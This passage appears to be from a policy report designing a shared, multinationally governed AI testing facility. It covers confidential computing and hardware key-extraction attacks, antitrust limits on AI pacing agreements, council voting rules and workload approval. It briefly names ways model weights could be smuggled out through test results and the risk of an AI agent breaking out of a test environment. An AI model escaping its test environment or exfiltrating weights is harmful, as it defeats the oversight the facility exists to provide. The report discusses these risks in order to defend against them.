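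Physical attacks are a more immediate problem. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published one called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its main board, watched the encrypted traffic and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. With those keys they could also make a machine falsely appear to protect an NVIDIA accelerator. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such attacks. That may be acceptable in an ordinary cloud, where customers trust the provider to guard the building, but the facility's users are worried about the very body that guards it.

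Even with encryption, the operator can still see how many chips a job uses and how long it runs, and can switch it off. A tester's program also has to run beside the model inside the protected area, where it could be used to smuggle out the weights among its results. A cap on outgoing data would help. At one gigabyte a day, extracting a two-terabyte model would take more than five years.

Confidential computing therefore narrows the difference between operators. Neither A's agency nor a treaty organisation could copy a model with a few commands, and a thief would need special equipment and time alone with a server. The choice of operator would still decide who controls physical access to the servers. A treaty organisation could require two people from different states to attend every repair. An agency could adopt the same rule, but A's minister might be able to override it, and A's intelligence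 service would have the skills to exploit unsupervised access.

### What competition law allows

Even after solving their security problems, companies would need to know whether the law allows rivals to work together. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Using the same test site is unlikely to break it, but agreeing to delay new models might. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see such an agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

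The law firm thinks existing exemptions give only partial protection. The main one is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, whose original 1984 version gave SEMATECH some legal protection. Under the Act, courts must weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harms. If the partners notify the government, anyone who sues successfully can recover actual losses but not the usual triple damages. The Act does not legalize agreements to slow down.

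The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wanted the US government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. Four consumers sued within days. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

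US officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging". But Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests two routes that need no new law. Companies can ask the department to review a specific plan, or follow a 2014 government statement that allows them to share technical information about cyber threats. That statement gives little guidance on coordinating the pace of development or release dates.

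In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the companies, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether cooperation between the companies needs special protection.

The facility's testing and safety research would probably be lawful if its rules were narrow. Companies should exchange test methods and descriptions of threats, but not release dates, prices or plans for new models. The operator should also admit any developer that meets published security standards, since excluding a smaller competitor could itself break competition law. In the EU, research agreements between competitors qualify for an automatic exemption only if the companies' combined market share is at most 25 per cent. The largest AI companies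 might well exceed that, and would then have to justify their agreement on its merits.

A public operator would have an advantage because its staff could receive confidential information from each company and keep it from the others, and governments could make the decisions that affect all of them. If the companies are members of a nonprofit, a court may treat the nonprofit's decisions as agreements among rivals. Using a public operator would not excuse private deals between the companies.

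### How far the companies already cooperate

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This cooperation is useful, but it does not require members to hand their models to competitors.

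Anthropic went further in September 2026 when it promised to embed outside evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, organisations such as METR would have continuing, employee-like access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation as well as Anthropic's own voluntary steps, so Amodei does not seem to regard voluntary pledges as enough.

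OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details are less certain because they come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the body is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, although FINRA answers to a federal regulator. There has been no reliable report of a launch.

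The companies may eventually need somewhere to run tests. A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an AI safety organisation. The working group had not decided whether the organisation should test models itself, and some members doubted that the US government's testing centre had enough resources. A shared facility could fill the gap, although, according to the same account, the first round of assessments is expected to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers. Rivals outside the founding group would have reason to distrust a facility that only the three founding companies controlled.

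The Paris declaration of November has different signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, up from seven in the first reports, and says they agreed to allow some independent testing. Google, which is helping to plan the other scheme, did not sign, and neither did Meta, so no existing agreement covers all the leading developers.

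### Brundage's growing coalition

Brundage's proposal to merge frontier AI efforts begins with a small coalition of companies and countries. They would cooperate first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, and only later on building more capable models. He wants the United States to lead from the start and thinks the coalition cannot put off the question of China for long.

He suggests that companies build trust through small, matching steps. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would do the same, and the first would then raise its commitment to 3 per cent. No company would have to take a large risk at any one time. For a company with a million accelerators, the first step would be 10,000, as many as the whole hypothetical facility has.

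Conditional commitments would deal with the fear of going first. Each of the three companies could promise to submit a model for testing only if the other two did too. If one refused, none would have given anything away. The promise could also include a date and a minimum capability, so nobody could satisfy it with an obsolete model.

Starting with a small contribution works better for computing power than for model weights. A company can lend 1 per cent of its chips and take them back after a disagreement. But 1 per cent of a model is useless for most tests, and the company cannot recall a stolen copy. Companies would do better to start with older models and take larger risks only after the cluster's security has withstood serious attempts to break it.

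Brundage also suggests that companies might share power and physical security but keep separate chips. This would make sense in the hypothetical facility, where each company could have its own locked racks, but it would waste capacity. If each company reserved 1,000 accelerators and used them a third of the time, an average of 2,000, a fifth of the facility's total, would sit idle.

The later stages of his plan are a poor fit for a neutral operator. He wants companies to test one another's models directly, which would expose their methods, and eventually to pool the secrets that are now their main advantage. He suspects that some of this would need special permission under competition law. The early security work does not depend on the merger, so companies could support it even if they expected to remain rivals.

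### Why a company with more chips would come

A leading company has its own cluster, so it would not join a shared one for the computing power. Embedded evaluators could examine its model on the company's cluster, where they would see more of how the model was trained and the weights would not have to be moved. If the only aim is to find dangerous behaviour before release, this arrangement needs no treaty and is probably better than a shared cluster.

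The shared facility has the advantage when rivals or governments need to trust the result. A neutral operator could test three rivals' models under the same conditions, and each company would know that the others had faced the same test. If several governments accepted the result, the companies could also avoid separate tests in each country. This would be very valuable if the 21 countries that called for mandatory testing put it into law and agreed to recognise the facility's work.

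Brundage thinks companies could also see a joint project as protection against nationalisation or crippling regulation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a stronger incentive, making access to advanced chips depend on taking part in his scheme for governing AI. The four states could not do this without the United States, because they don't control the chip supply. Belfield also wrote that no company's security at the time was likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders. If that is still true of some developers, a well-guarded facility could protect their models better than they do, but they would want evidence of this before moving anything.

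Smaller developers have more to gain. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, has objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. A facility with open admission would give a company like his computing time and test results that carry the same weight as a larger rival's. Smaller developers may therefore join first, which would help the operator prove its security on models that are less tempting to steal. But the facility would not yet be testing the most dangerous models. The largest companies would probably not submit their models until governments made the facility's tests a condition of selling in their markets.

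## Seats, votes and vetoes on a joint council

Governments that made the facility's tests compulsory would still have to agree on how to run it, and they would do so in a council where each member state has a seat. A treaty organisation answers to its council, but a national agency answers to its own ministers unless its government agrees to share control.

### What the director should decide alone

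The council should set the budget, appoint and dismiss the director, admit and expel members, and write the rules on who may use the machines and for how long. Members' interests clash on these matters, and the decisions can usually wait for a meeting. The director should hire most of the staff, schedule jobs, buy spare parts and stop a dangerous workload without asking anyone first. Even a council that met the same afternoon would be too late to stop an AI agent breaking out of a test environment. CERN's rules of procedure require ten days' notice of an extraordinary session, though the president can waive this in cases of extreme urgency (CERN, 2023).

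Members also have a reason to limit their own power. The Centre for Future Generations warns that countries with a lot of influence over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries. Its proposed board would receive quarterly reports but have no say in day-to-day operations.

A biased director could still do a lot of harm through small decisions. The director could always make B's jobs wait longest, for example, and no single delay would be important enough for the council to discuss. The council should therefore regularly receive figures on each member's waiting times and machine use. EuroHPC's director already has to report every year how much access time each state has used.

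CERN's council formally appoints the staff on the director-general's recommendation but can delegate this power. The four states might delegate most appointments but keep control over the few that come with unrestricted administrator accounts.

### CERN's equal votes

Each member state can send two delegates to CERN's council. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one represents the government and the other represents national scientific interests. They share one vote, so they have to settle any disagreement before the council votes.

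The required majority depends on the decision. The table takes the main rules from CERN's Convention and applies them to a council of four.

| Decision | Majority at CERN | Votes needed among four states |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a member or amend the Convention | All member states | 4 |
| Start a programme, appoint or dismiss the director-general, set the scale of contributions, expel a member | Two-thirds of all member states | 3 |
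| Adopt the budget | Two-thirds of the states present and voting | 3 if all four vote, fewer if some abstain |
| Most other matters | More than half of the states present and voting | 3 if all four vote, fewer if some abstain |

The rules in the last two rows would be dangerous in a small council. CERN treats an abstaining state as not voting and requires more than half of its members to be present. If three of the four states attended and two of them abstained, the third could adopt the budget or decide an ordinary matter alone. This is very unlikely at CERN, which has about 25 members. The four states should therefore require a minimum number of votes in favour. They would also need to change the rule that five member states can demand an extraordinary session.

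CERN's council has two main committees, the Finance Committee and the Scientific Policy Committee. Every member state has a representative on the Finance Committee, which follows the council's voting rules and examines the budget before the council sees it. If the Finance Committee does not support a proposal that needs its recommendation, the council discusses the proposal and sends it back. The council can vote without the committee's support only after the committee has reconsidered the proposal. The council chooses scientists for the Scientific Policy Committee based on their expertise, regardless of nationality.

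CERN also lets members choose which programmes to join, as long as they join at least one of the basic ones. A state that stays out of a programme doesn't pay for it and generally can't vote on its details. Starting a programme requires approval from two-thirds of all members and two-thirds of those taking part. Under a rule like this, A and B could pay for tests that C and D found too sensitive or too expensive, but they would still need C or D to approve the programme.

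### EuroHPC's weighted votes

EuroHPC's governing board has one representative from the European Commission, who votes for the EU, and one from each participating state. Under statutes the EU adopted in 2021, it holds half the votes and must cast them as a block, so nothing passes without its agreement. How the states divide the other half depends on the decision.

The states have equal votes on general administration, which includes appointing the director. A decision needs the EU's support and at least half of the states' votes. Among the states, only EU members vote on the strategy for buying supercomputers, and the EU needs the support of 55 per cent of them, representing 65 per cent of their combined population. When the board votes on a tender for a particular machine or on whether to sell it, each state's votes depend on how much it has contributed to that machine. The decision needs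 75 per cent of all votes, including those of absent members.

The 75 per cent rule favours large contributors. The EU holds 50 per cent of the votes, so reaching 75 per cent also requires the support of states with at least half of the states' votes. A state that contributed more than half of the states' funding for a machine can therefore block its sale. If only one state contributed, it and the EU each have a veto.

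The four states could sensibly copy the idea of weighting votes only when a decision is mainly about money. They should not give one member half the votes, as EuroHPC does with the EU. That is tolerable in EuroHPC because the EU is not a country competing with the others for machine time, but no member of the invented facility could be in that position.

### How the four states would vote

Suppose the four states divide the votes as they divide the costs, so that A has 40, B 25, C 20 and D 15. If every decision needs two-thirds of the 100 votes, or 67, no two states can pass one together, since even A and B have only 65. B, C and D together have 60, so no decision can pass without A.

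| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 85 | A, B and C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B and D |
| A, C, D | 75 | A, C and D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A |

A belongs to every winning coalition, so it has a veto. The Banzhaf power index measures how often each member's vote is decisive. It is the number of times a member appears in the last column, divided by the column's ten entries. A appears four times and the others twice each, so A has 40 per cent of the power and B, C and D have 20 per cent each. B pays €80 million more than D over three years but has the same power.

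If each of the four states had one vote and a decision needed three, any three states could pass it. Each would have 25 per cent of the power, and none would have a veto. The only difference from the weighted system is that B, C and D could act without A. The weighted system is therefore equivalent to one vote each with a veto for A, though this is hard to see from the vote weights.

Small changes in the threshold also have odd effects.

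| Rule | A | B | C | D | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, two-thirds needed | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | A |
| Weighted votes, 60 needed | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% | None |
| Weighted votes, 51 needed | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | None |
| One vote each, three needed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | None |

Lowering the threshold from two-thirds to 60 votes removes A's veto but reduces D's power by more than half, because A can now win with either B or C. Voting rules in real treaties have had more extreme effects. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. All the other states had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could not change the result.

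The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic. B and D would have less influence than the table suggests if C nearly always voted with A. The index is better for catching mistakes like Luxembourg's than for deciding how much a vote is worth.

### A host with a veto

The host country would have considerable power even with a single vote, and more if its agency ran the machines. A veto in the council would let it protect a director who favoured its companies, block its own expulsion and stop the facility from being moved abroad.

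But A could fairly object to equal votes, since B, C and D could order thousands of new chips and send A 40 per cent of the bill. CERN's largest contributor pays about a fifth, which makes a single vote easier to accept. CERN's Convention also offers some protection against rising costs by letting the council set a minimum period for taking part in a programme and a spending limit for that period. Once the council has set these, it can't change either if a state in the programme votes against the change. The same rule would protect A's money without giving A a veto over the director, the access rules or audits. It would also protect D, which may have more trouble paying an unexpected bill.

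If A insisted on weighted votes for everything, the others could ask for a cap on its votes. With a two-thirds threshold, a member has a veto when it holds more than a third of the votes. If A accepted 30 votes instead of 40, the total would be 90, and B, C and D could reach two-thirds without A by combining their 60 votes.

Recruiting another member might be easier than persuading A to give up votes. If a fifth state joined and paid 20 per cent of the costs, the original four would pay the remaining 80 per cent. A's share would fall to 32 per cent and it would lose its veto.

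### Three proposed designs

The Centre for Future Generations gives the most detailed proposal for a council. Its Member Representative Board would have one political representative from each state and perhaps one from the European Commission, who could break ties. Votes could depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The Centre prefers political representatives to scientists because AI is already political, and it thinks a board that only looked neutral would invite covert influence. This is a good argument for government delegates, though pairing each with a scientist, as CERN does, would give the council members who can question the director on technical matters.

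Two expert boards would advise the political one. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on building and releasing larger models. It would also help write the institution's safety rules and audit compliance with them. The four states would do better to give the writing and the auditing to separate bodies, because people who have written a rule are less likely to notice that it doesn't work.

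Some of the Centre's safeguards would cause trouble in a facility meant to be neutral. A supermajority would have to approve each state's representative, so under the weighted rule A could reject B's choice of delegate. Strategic decisions might also need separate supermajorities among the founding members and the full membership. That protects the original mission, but a large state that joined later, such as China, would probably resent it.

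The Responsible Governance Plan is more useful. Under it, members would agree in advance how to tighten control if AI systems crossed certain danger thresholds. The four states could agree on such rules more easily before they knew whose model would trigger them.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a far more drastic body. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other development. Votes there would matter much more than votes at CERN, because a state that loses a vote at CERN can still do physics at home, while a member of MAGIC could not develop advanced AI on its own. Every large state would therefore have a strong reason to demand a veto, and a council with many vetoes might be unable to act. The paper does not address whether states could be persuaded to accept the ban.

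Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train frontier models. It would begin with a pilot project, increase investment gradually based on the results, later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. He thinks this could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. That may be true, but the United States would lead the partnership by design, so China would have no reason to regard it as neutral. The allies' votes would also be worth little if Washington could stop the supply of chips.

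The Centre's board comes closest of the three to what the facility needs, provided A has no veto over the other states' delegates. Belfield's pilot is also worth copying, since the four states could test their voting rules while the stakes were low.

### Whether companies should vote

The three AI companies would bring the models and might pay fees, so they could reasonably ask for seats. But if each had a vote alongside the four states, a two-thirds majority would require five of the seven votes, and the companies could block any decision by voting together. They might use this power to keep out a fourth company or weaken the tests.

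EuroHPC admits industry associations as private members but gives them no votes. The associations' chairs can join board meeting discussions as observers. Private members also draft the research agenda and can appoint up to six of the twelve people on one of EuroHPC's advisory groups. The Centre for Future Generations would likewise limit companies to an advisory role.

This seems right for the facility, but the right to give advice would not by itself protect a company whose model was already on the machines. The company's contract should require the operator to give notice of any change to the security rules and let the company remove its model before the change takes effect. This would protect the company better than one vote in seven, because the other members could not take away a contractual right by outvoting the company.

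States have conflicts of interest as well. A's delegate might have to vote on whether to admit a competitor of A's largest AI company, or on whether A's police broke the host agreement. CERN's rules address some of this. Its president gives up the role of delegate, must act impartially and hands over to a vice-president when an agenda item presents a conflict. CERN employees may not serve as delegates or advisers. If A's agency ran the facility, the same rule would keep the agency's employees out of A's delegation, but not officials from the ministry that oversees it.

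The four states could go further and require a member to stand aside when it has a direct interest. If a decision needs two-thirds of all members, a state that stands aside in effect counts as a no vote, so the rule should exclude that state from the total. In a dispute between a company from A and a company from B, only C and D would be left to vote, so the council should send such cases to an arbitrator.

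### A council above A's agency

The four states could use A's agency as operator and set up a joint council above it. By default the council would be advisory, because A's ministers and parliament would keep the powers they already have. B could tell whether the council was more than advisory by asking what would happen if it said no and the agency went ahead anyway.

The EU recently wrote a binding version of this arrangement for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that consortia of companies and other bodies will build and run. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU will pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more states must contribute at least as much. Each centre must have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that help fund the centre.

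The consortium is free to manage the centre, but it needs the body's explicit approval before it makes certain access agreements with foreign organisations, changes who controls the centre, moves critical equipment out of the EU or significantly changes the centre's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over the agreement between them. So public funders can have a binding veto over an operator even when they pay a minority of the costs. B, C and D, which would pay 60 per cent, could ask A for a veto at least as strong.

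| Power | Advisory council | Binding council |
|---|---|---|
| Director | A's agency consults the council | The agency cannot appoint or dismiss the director without the council's vote |
| Money | The agency shows the council its accounts | The council holds the members' contributions and releases them in instalments |
| Access rules | The agency considers the council's views | A's law obliges the agency to follow the council's rules |
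| Records | The agency writes reports | The council's inspectors receive their own copy of the logs |
| Security directions | Ministers may tell the council afterwards | Ministers must tell the council at once, and a tribunal can review the direction |
| Choice of operator | The council can complain | The council can end the agency's contract and hire another operator |

The powers over access rules and security directions would need a change in A's law, which a later parliament might reverse. The EU does not have quite the same problem with its gigafactories because EU law takes precedence over its member states' laws. The council's power over money is safer because B, C and D could use it without A's help. The power to replace the operator would be almost as safe if the members owned the chips, though a new operator would still need A's permission to work in the building.

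The council would need its own legal personality to hold money and sign contracts. The four states would then have created a consortium after all, though it might have a secretariat of five people instead of a machine hall and 75 staff.

### When the council cannot agree

Four equal votes can split two against two. The Centre for Future Generations would let the Commission's representative break a tie, but the facility has no obvious equivalent. An elected president could break ties instead, as long as he or she was no longer a delegate. B, C and D would be wise to choose a president from outside A, since A is also the host.

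A casting vote can't break a deadlock if the rules require three votes or unanimity. The World Trade Organization appoints the members of its appeals body by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017 without leaving the organization or breaking its voting rules, and from December 2019 the body had too few members to hear a case.

The treaty should therefore say what happens if the council takes no decision. For the budget, the members could borrow an EU rule. When the EU begins a year without an agreed budget, it can generally spend a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. The invented facility's staff, energy and other running costs come to about €53 million a year, so the operator would need roughly €4.4 million a month. It could not buy new chips until the council agreed a budget.

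The treaty should specify who becomes acting director if the director's term ends without a successor. CERN's council can appoint an acting director when it postpones a decision, but a deadlocked council might not agree on one. In EuroHPC, the Commission can send one of its own officials as interim director. If A had a similar right, it would have a reason to prolong the dispute. The four states could instead require the director and deputy to come from different countries and let the deputy take over automatically.

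The default rules for when the council cannot agree also affect how members bargain. If the machines keep running under the old rules, the states that like those rules, probably including the host, have little reason to compromise. If everything stops, any member that can block a decision can demand concessions in return for its vote. It seems best to let existing work continue and delay new commitments until the council agrees. But dangerous workloads that need special approval should not run until they have it.

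A court can settle disagreements about what the treaty means. CERN's members can take such disputes to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method. Cases there usually last for years, so an arbitration panel with a deadline of a few months would better suit a compute cluster, whose machines become obsolete in about four years.

### Arrears, expulsion and withdrawal

A CERN member automatically loses its vote when it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous year together. Under that rule, D, which would pay €40 million a year, could owe €80 million and still vote. EuroHPC is much stricter. Its director gives a member that has fallen behind a reasonable period to pay. If the member still has not paid, it loses its vote until it does, and the board considers whether to expel it.

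CERN can restore a state's vote if the state could not pay for reasons beyond its control and agrees to a repayment plan. This would help a member whose bank refused to transfer money because of sanctions. But two-thirds of all member states must agree, so in a council of four, with D unable to vote, A, B and C would all have to approve. A blocked account for D's payments would avoid the need for that decision.

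The council also needs penalties lighter than expulsion. The Centre for Future Generations suggests first suspending a member's votes or restricting its access to sensitive technology. It would reserve expulsion for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the institution's mission. Under equal votes, B, C and D could expel A by three votes to one, but they would still have to remove the machines from A's territory.

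A member of EuroHPC can leave six months after giving notice and remains responsible only for obligations that EuroHPC approved or took on before the notice. Countries that belonged to EuroHPC under its original rules and helped pay for its first supercomputers keep a vote on decisions about those machines if they leave. This is sensible, because their money is still tied up in the hardware.

Suppose B leaves the hypothetical facility after two years. The chips and network cost €465 million, of which B paid €116 million. The Centre estimates that AI chips last four years on average, so if the equipment loses value evenly, B's share is now worth €58 million. The other states could pay B that amount, but they might not have the money in that year's budget.

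If B had kept legal title to the chips it paid for, it could take 2,500 accelerators home. It would probably need American permission to move them, and it would not get a working cluster, because it would leave behind most of the network, cooling and power equipment. The other members would lose a quarter of their capacity.

Continued access would often be better for both sides. When a gigafactory consortium takes over the EU's part of the hardware, the Council of the European Union requires the remaining value to become access time for the EU. Similarly, B could keep using a quarter of the machine for two more years if it paid its share of the running costs. This would work after a friendly departure but probably not after a serious quarrel, so B should be able to choose the money instead.

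A's departure would be harder to deal with because the machines would stay in A. When EuroHPC closes, a host that takes over a supercomputer pays for its residual value. In the invented facility, B, C and D paid €279 million towards the chips and network. If A had to pay only the residual value, the price of forcing them out and taking their share would fall every year, to about €140 million after two years and €70 million after three. The treaty should require a departing host to pay the cost of building equivalent capacity elsewhere, and to keep the facility open to the others until they have moved.

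The members should also decide in advance who would sell the assets if the whole facility closed. At CERN, the state where the organisation has its seat is responsible for this, but A could hardly be impartial if its agency wanted to buy the machines. EuroHPC's board appoints liquidators, who must follow the board's decisions. The four states could do the same and exclude A from the vote on any sale to its agency.

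## How workloads are approved and checked

The facility would receive requests to run jobs every day. Suppose a company from state B wants to test how well its unreleased model can break into computer networks, and asks for 500 accelerators for three weeks. That is about 250,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.3 per cent of what the hypothetical facility could supply in a year. Someone has to decide whether the test is safe and worth running, and someone has to check that the company runs the test it described.

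### How supercomputers choose their projects

Public supercomputers already have procedures for allocating machine time. INCITE, a US programme open to researchers from any country, allocates 60 per cent of the time on the largest computers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. Under its call for 2027, international panels judge the science, and the computing centres check whether the applicants' software is ready for the machine. A committee of the centres' directors and senior managers then makes the awards, based mainly on potential impact.

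For 2026, INCITE (2025) accepted 75 of 143 proposals, or 52 per cent. Applications closed on 16 June 2025, according to ALCF's *US DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2026*, and the results came out five months later, on 17 November. The expert review takes four of those months. For 2024 the programme accepted 75 of 108 proposals, or 69 per cent, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. The acceptance rate fell because the programme received more proposals for the same number of awards.

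INCITE commits a tenth of its computing time to researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years, according to OLCF (2026), the computing centre at Oak Ridge. The four states could reserve time for small AI companies in the same way.

EuroHPC offers several ways to apply, and small requests get much faster answers. The table uses figures from the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025). A node is a server that usually holds several GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator.

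| Type of access | Size of award | Time to a decision | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 2 weeks | Feasibility, innovation and impact |
| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 1 month | Feasibility, excellence, impact and quality of the plan |
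| Regular | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 4 months | The same |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 6 months | The same |

The company from B would fall under Large Scale and could expect an answer in two weeks. Academic users may wait much longer than the times in the table, because Regular Access has only two deadlines a year. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists them as 30 March and 4 September, so a team that missed the March deadline by a day might not get a decision until early January. EuroHPC JU (2025) promised access within four months of each deadline, but scheduled decisions on September 2025 applications for the end of February 2026.

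EuroHPC does not seem to have a published acceptance rate. EuroHPC JU counted 355 awards in its three main types of access up to October 2024 but did not say how many teams had applied.

The two programmes also differ in who makes the final decision. At INCITE, managers at the national laboratories do. At EuroHPC, scientists rank the larger proposals and the governing board, where the member states sit, adopts the list. EuroHPC JU records that the board approved the eighth round of Extreme Scale projects on 17 November 2026. The board can also grant special access to a strategic project. EuroHPC JU describes one such case, in which the director assessed the request, the European Commission gave an opinion on its strategic importance, and the board then decided on the basis of the assessment and a set of conditions. The four states should be wary of copying this procedure for company tests,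 because governments could then vote on individual jobs submitted by their own companies' competitors.

Neither programme's published criteria cover whether a project is dangerous. INCITE asks applicants to declare sensitive or export-controlled data, but it does so to protect the data. It also forbids them to include proprietary information in their proposals. Scientific reviewers can manage without that information, but someone judging the safety of an unreleased model would need it.

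### Committees that judge danger

American universities and laboratories have institutional biosafety committees, which judge the danger of experiments with engineered genetic material under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. Members may not review projects in which they take part or have a direct financial interest.

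The guidelines sort experiments by risk. Some are exempt, and for others the researcher only has to notify the committee when work begins. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval first, and a few also need NIH approval. The committee checks that the laboratory has the right level of containment, on a scale from one to four.

The facility could borrow this sorting so that its own committee would see only the jobs that need judgement.

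| Class | Examples | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Interpretability research on an open-weight model, dummy workloads | Nobody, if the job meets published rules |
| Notified | Ordinary tests of an unreleased model, with no outside connection | The safety officer, though the committee can call the job in |
| Reviewed | Tests of cyberattack or weapons skills, training that makes a model more capable | The committee, before the job starts |
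| Barred | Anything the founding treaty or law forbids | Nobody can approve it |

Sorting tests by danger would be harder for AI than for biology. Biologists have lists of organisms grouped by the harm they cause, but the danger of an AI test depends on what the model can do, which may be what the test is meant to find out. So the rules should rely on facts people can check in advance, such as the subject of the test, the number of accelerators, and whether the job changes the model's weights. The safety officer should also add up all requests from companies with the same owner, so that a user can't split a large job into several routine ones.

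The institution that appoints a biosafety committee also benefits from the research the committee reviews. This weakness would matter more in a shared facility. If A's agency appointed the workload approval committee, B's company might suspect the committee of refusing foreigners risky tests that it allowed A's scientists to run. It would be better for a joint council to appoint the members.

### One request from application to appeal

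The application from B's company should have an open part and a sealed part. The open part would name the company's owners and give the size, length and general type of the job. The sealed part would describe the model and the planned attacks. Only the safety reviewers would read it, on machines inside the facility. Because the request involves cyberattacks, the safety officer could put it in the reviewed class within two working days.

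Reviewers must be checked for conflicts of interest before anyone opens the sealed part, because they cannot forget a competitor's plans once they have read them. A substitute would replace any reviewer who recently worked for one of the other two companies.

B's company would be paying for its test, so scientific reviewers would not need to rank it against other projects. They should still check that the test can answer its question, because a badly designed test carries the same risks and nobody learns anything from it. University researchers who want free computing time would go through a competition like INCITE's, perhaps within each state's share under a formula like the weather centre's.

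The safety reviewers might approve the test on condition that the model has no connection to outside networks and attacks only practice machines on an agreed list. They might also require the company to delete the model's weights from the facility when the test ends. The administrators would then put the job in the queue. A duty officer would watch it and could stop it at any hour.

EuroHPC users must submit a final report within three months of finishing, and the University of Stuttgart warns them that a missing report may disqualify anyone in the research group from later calls. Users with larger awards must also publish their results. Publishing a successful method of cyberattack would be reckless, so B's company should give its full report to the safety reviewers and a summary to the members.

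| Step | National agency | Treaty organisation or nonprofit | Rule or committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Agency's user office | Operator's user office | Rule |
| Sorting by risk | Agency's safety officer | Operator's safety officer | Rule, with doubtful cases going to the committee |
| Conflict check | Agency's lawyers | Council's secretariat | Rule |
| Scientific review | Outside experts whom the agency picks | Outside experts from lists that the council approves | Committee for large requests for free time |
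| Safety review and conditions | Workload approval committee, if the agency delegates the power | Workload approval committee | Committee for the reviewed class |
| Scheduling | Agency's administrators | Operator's administrators | Rule |
| Monitoring | Agency's duty officer | Operator's duty officer, with a colleague from another state | Rule |
| Report | Company to the committee, through the agency | Company to the committee | Rule |
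| Appeal | Independent panel, then A's courts | Independent panel, then arbitration for a treaty organisation or A's courts for a nonprofit | Committee of people who did not take the first decision |

Only scientific ranking, the safety review of dangerous jobs, and appeals need a committee. Rules are faster for everything else, and they give an administrator less room to favour anyone. With two weeks for the safety review and a week in the queue, B's company could start the test within a month. Under INCITE's timetable, the company might have released the model before the test began.

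The choice of operator matters most when a government disagrees with the committee. If the agency ran the facility under rules like ARIA's, A's minister could overrule the committee with a security direction. The minister could not do this if a treaty organisation ran it. If a nonprofit ran it, A's courts could review or suspend its decisions.

### Five reviewers

The committee's voting rule determines how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose it has five members, each decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under majority voting, a forbidden job passes if at least three members are wrong. The probability is

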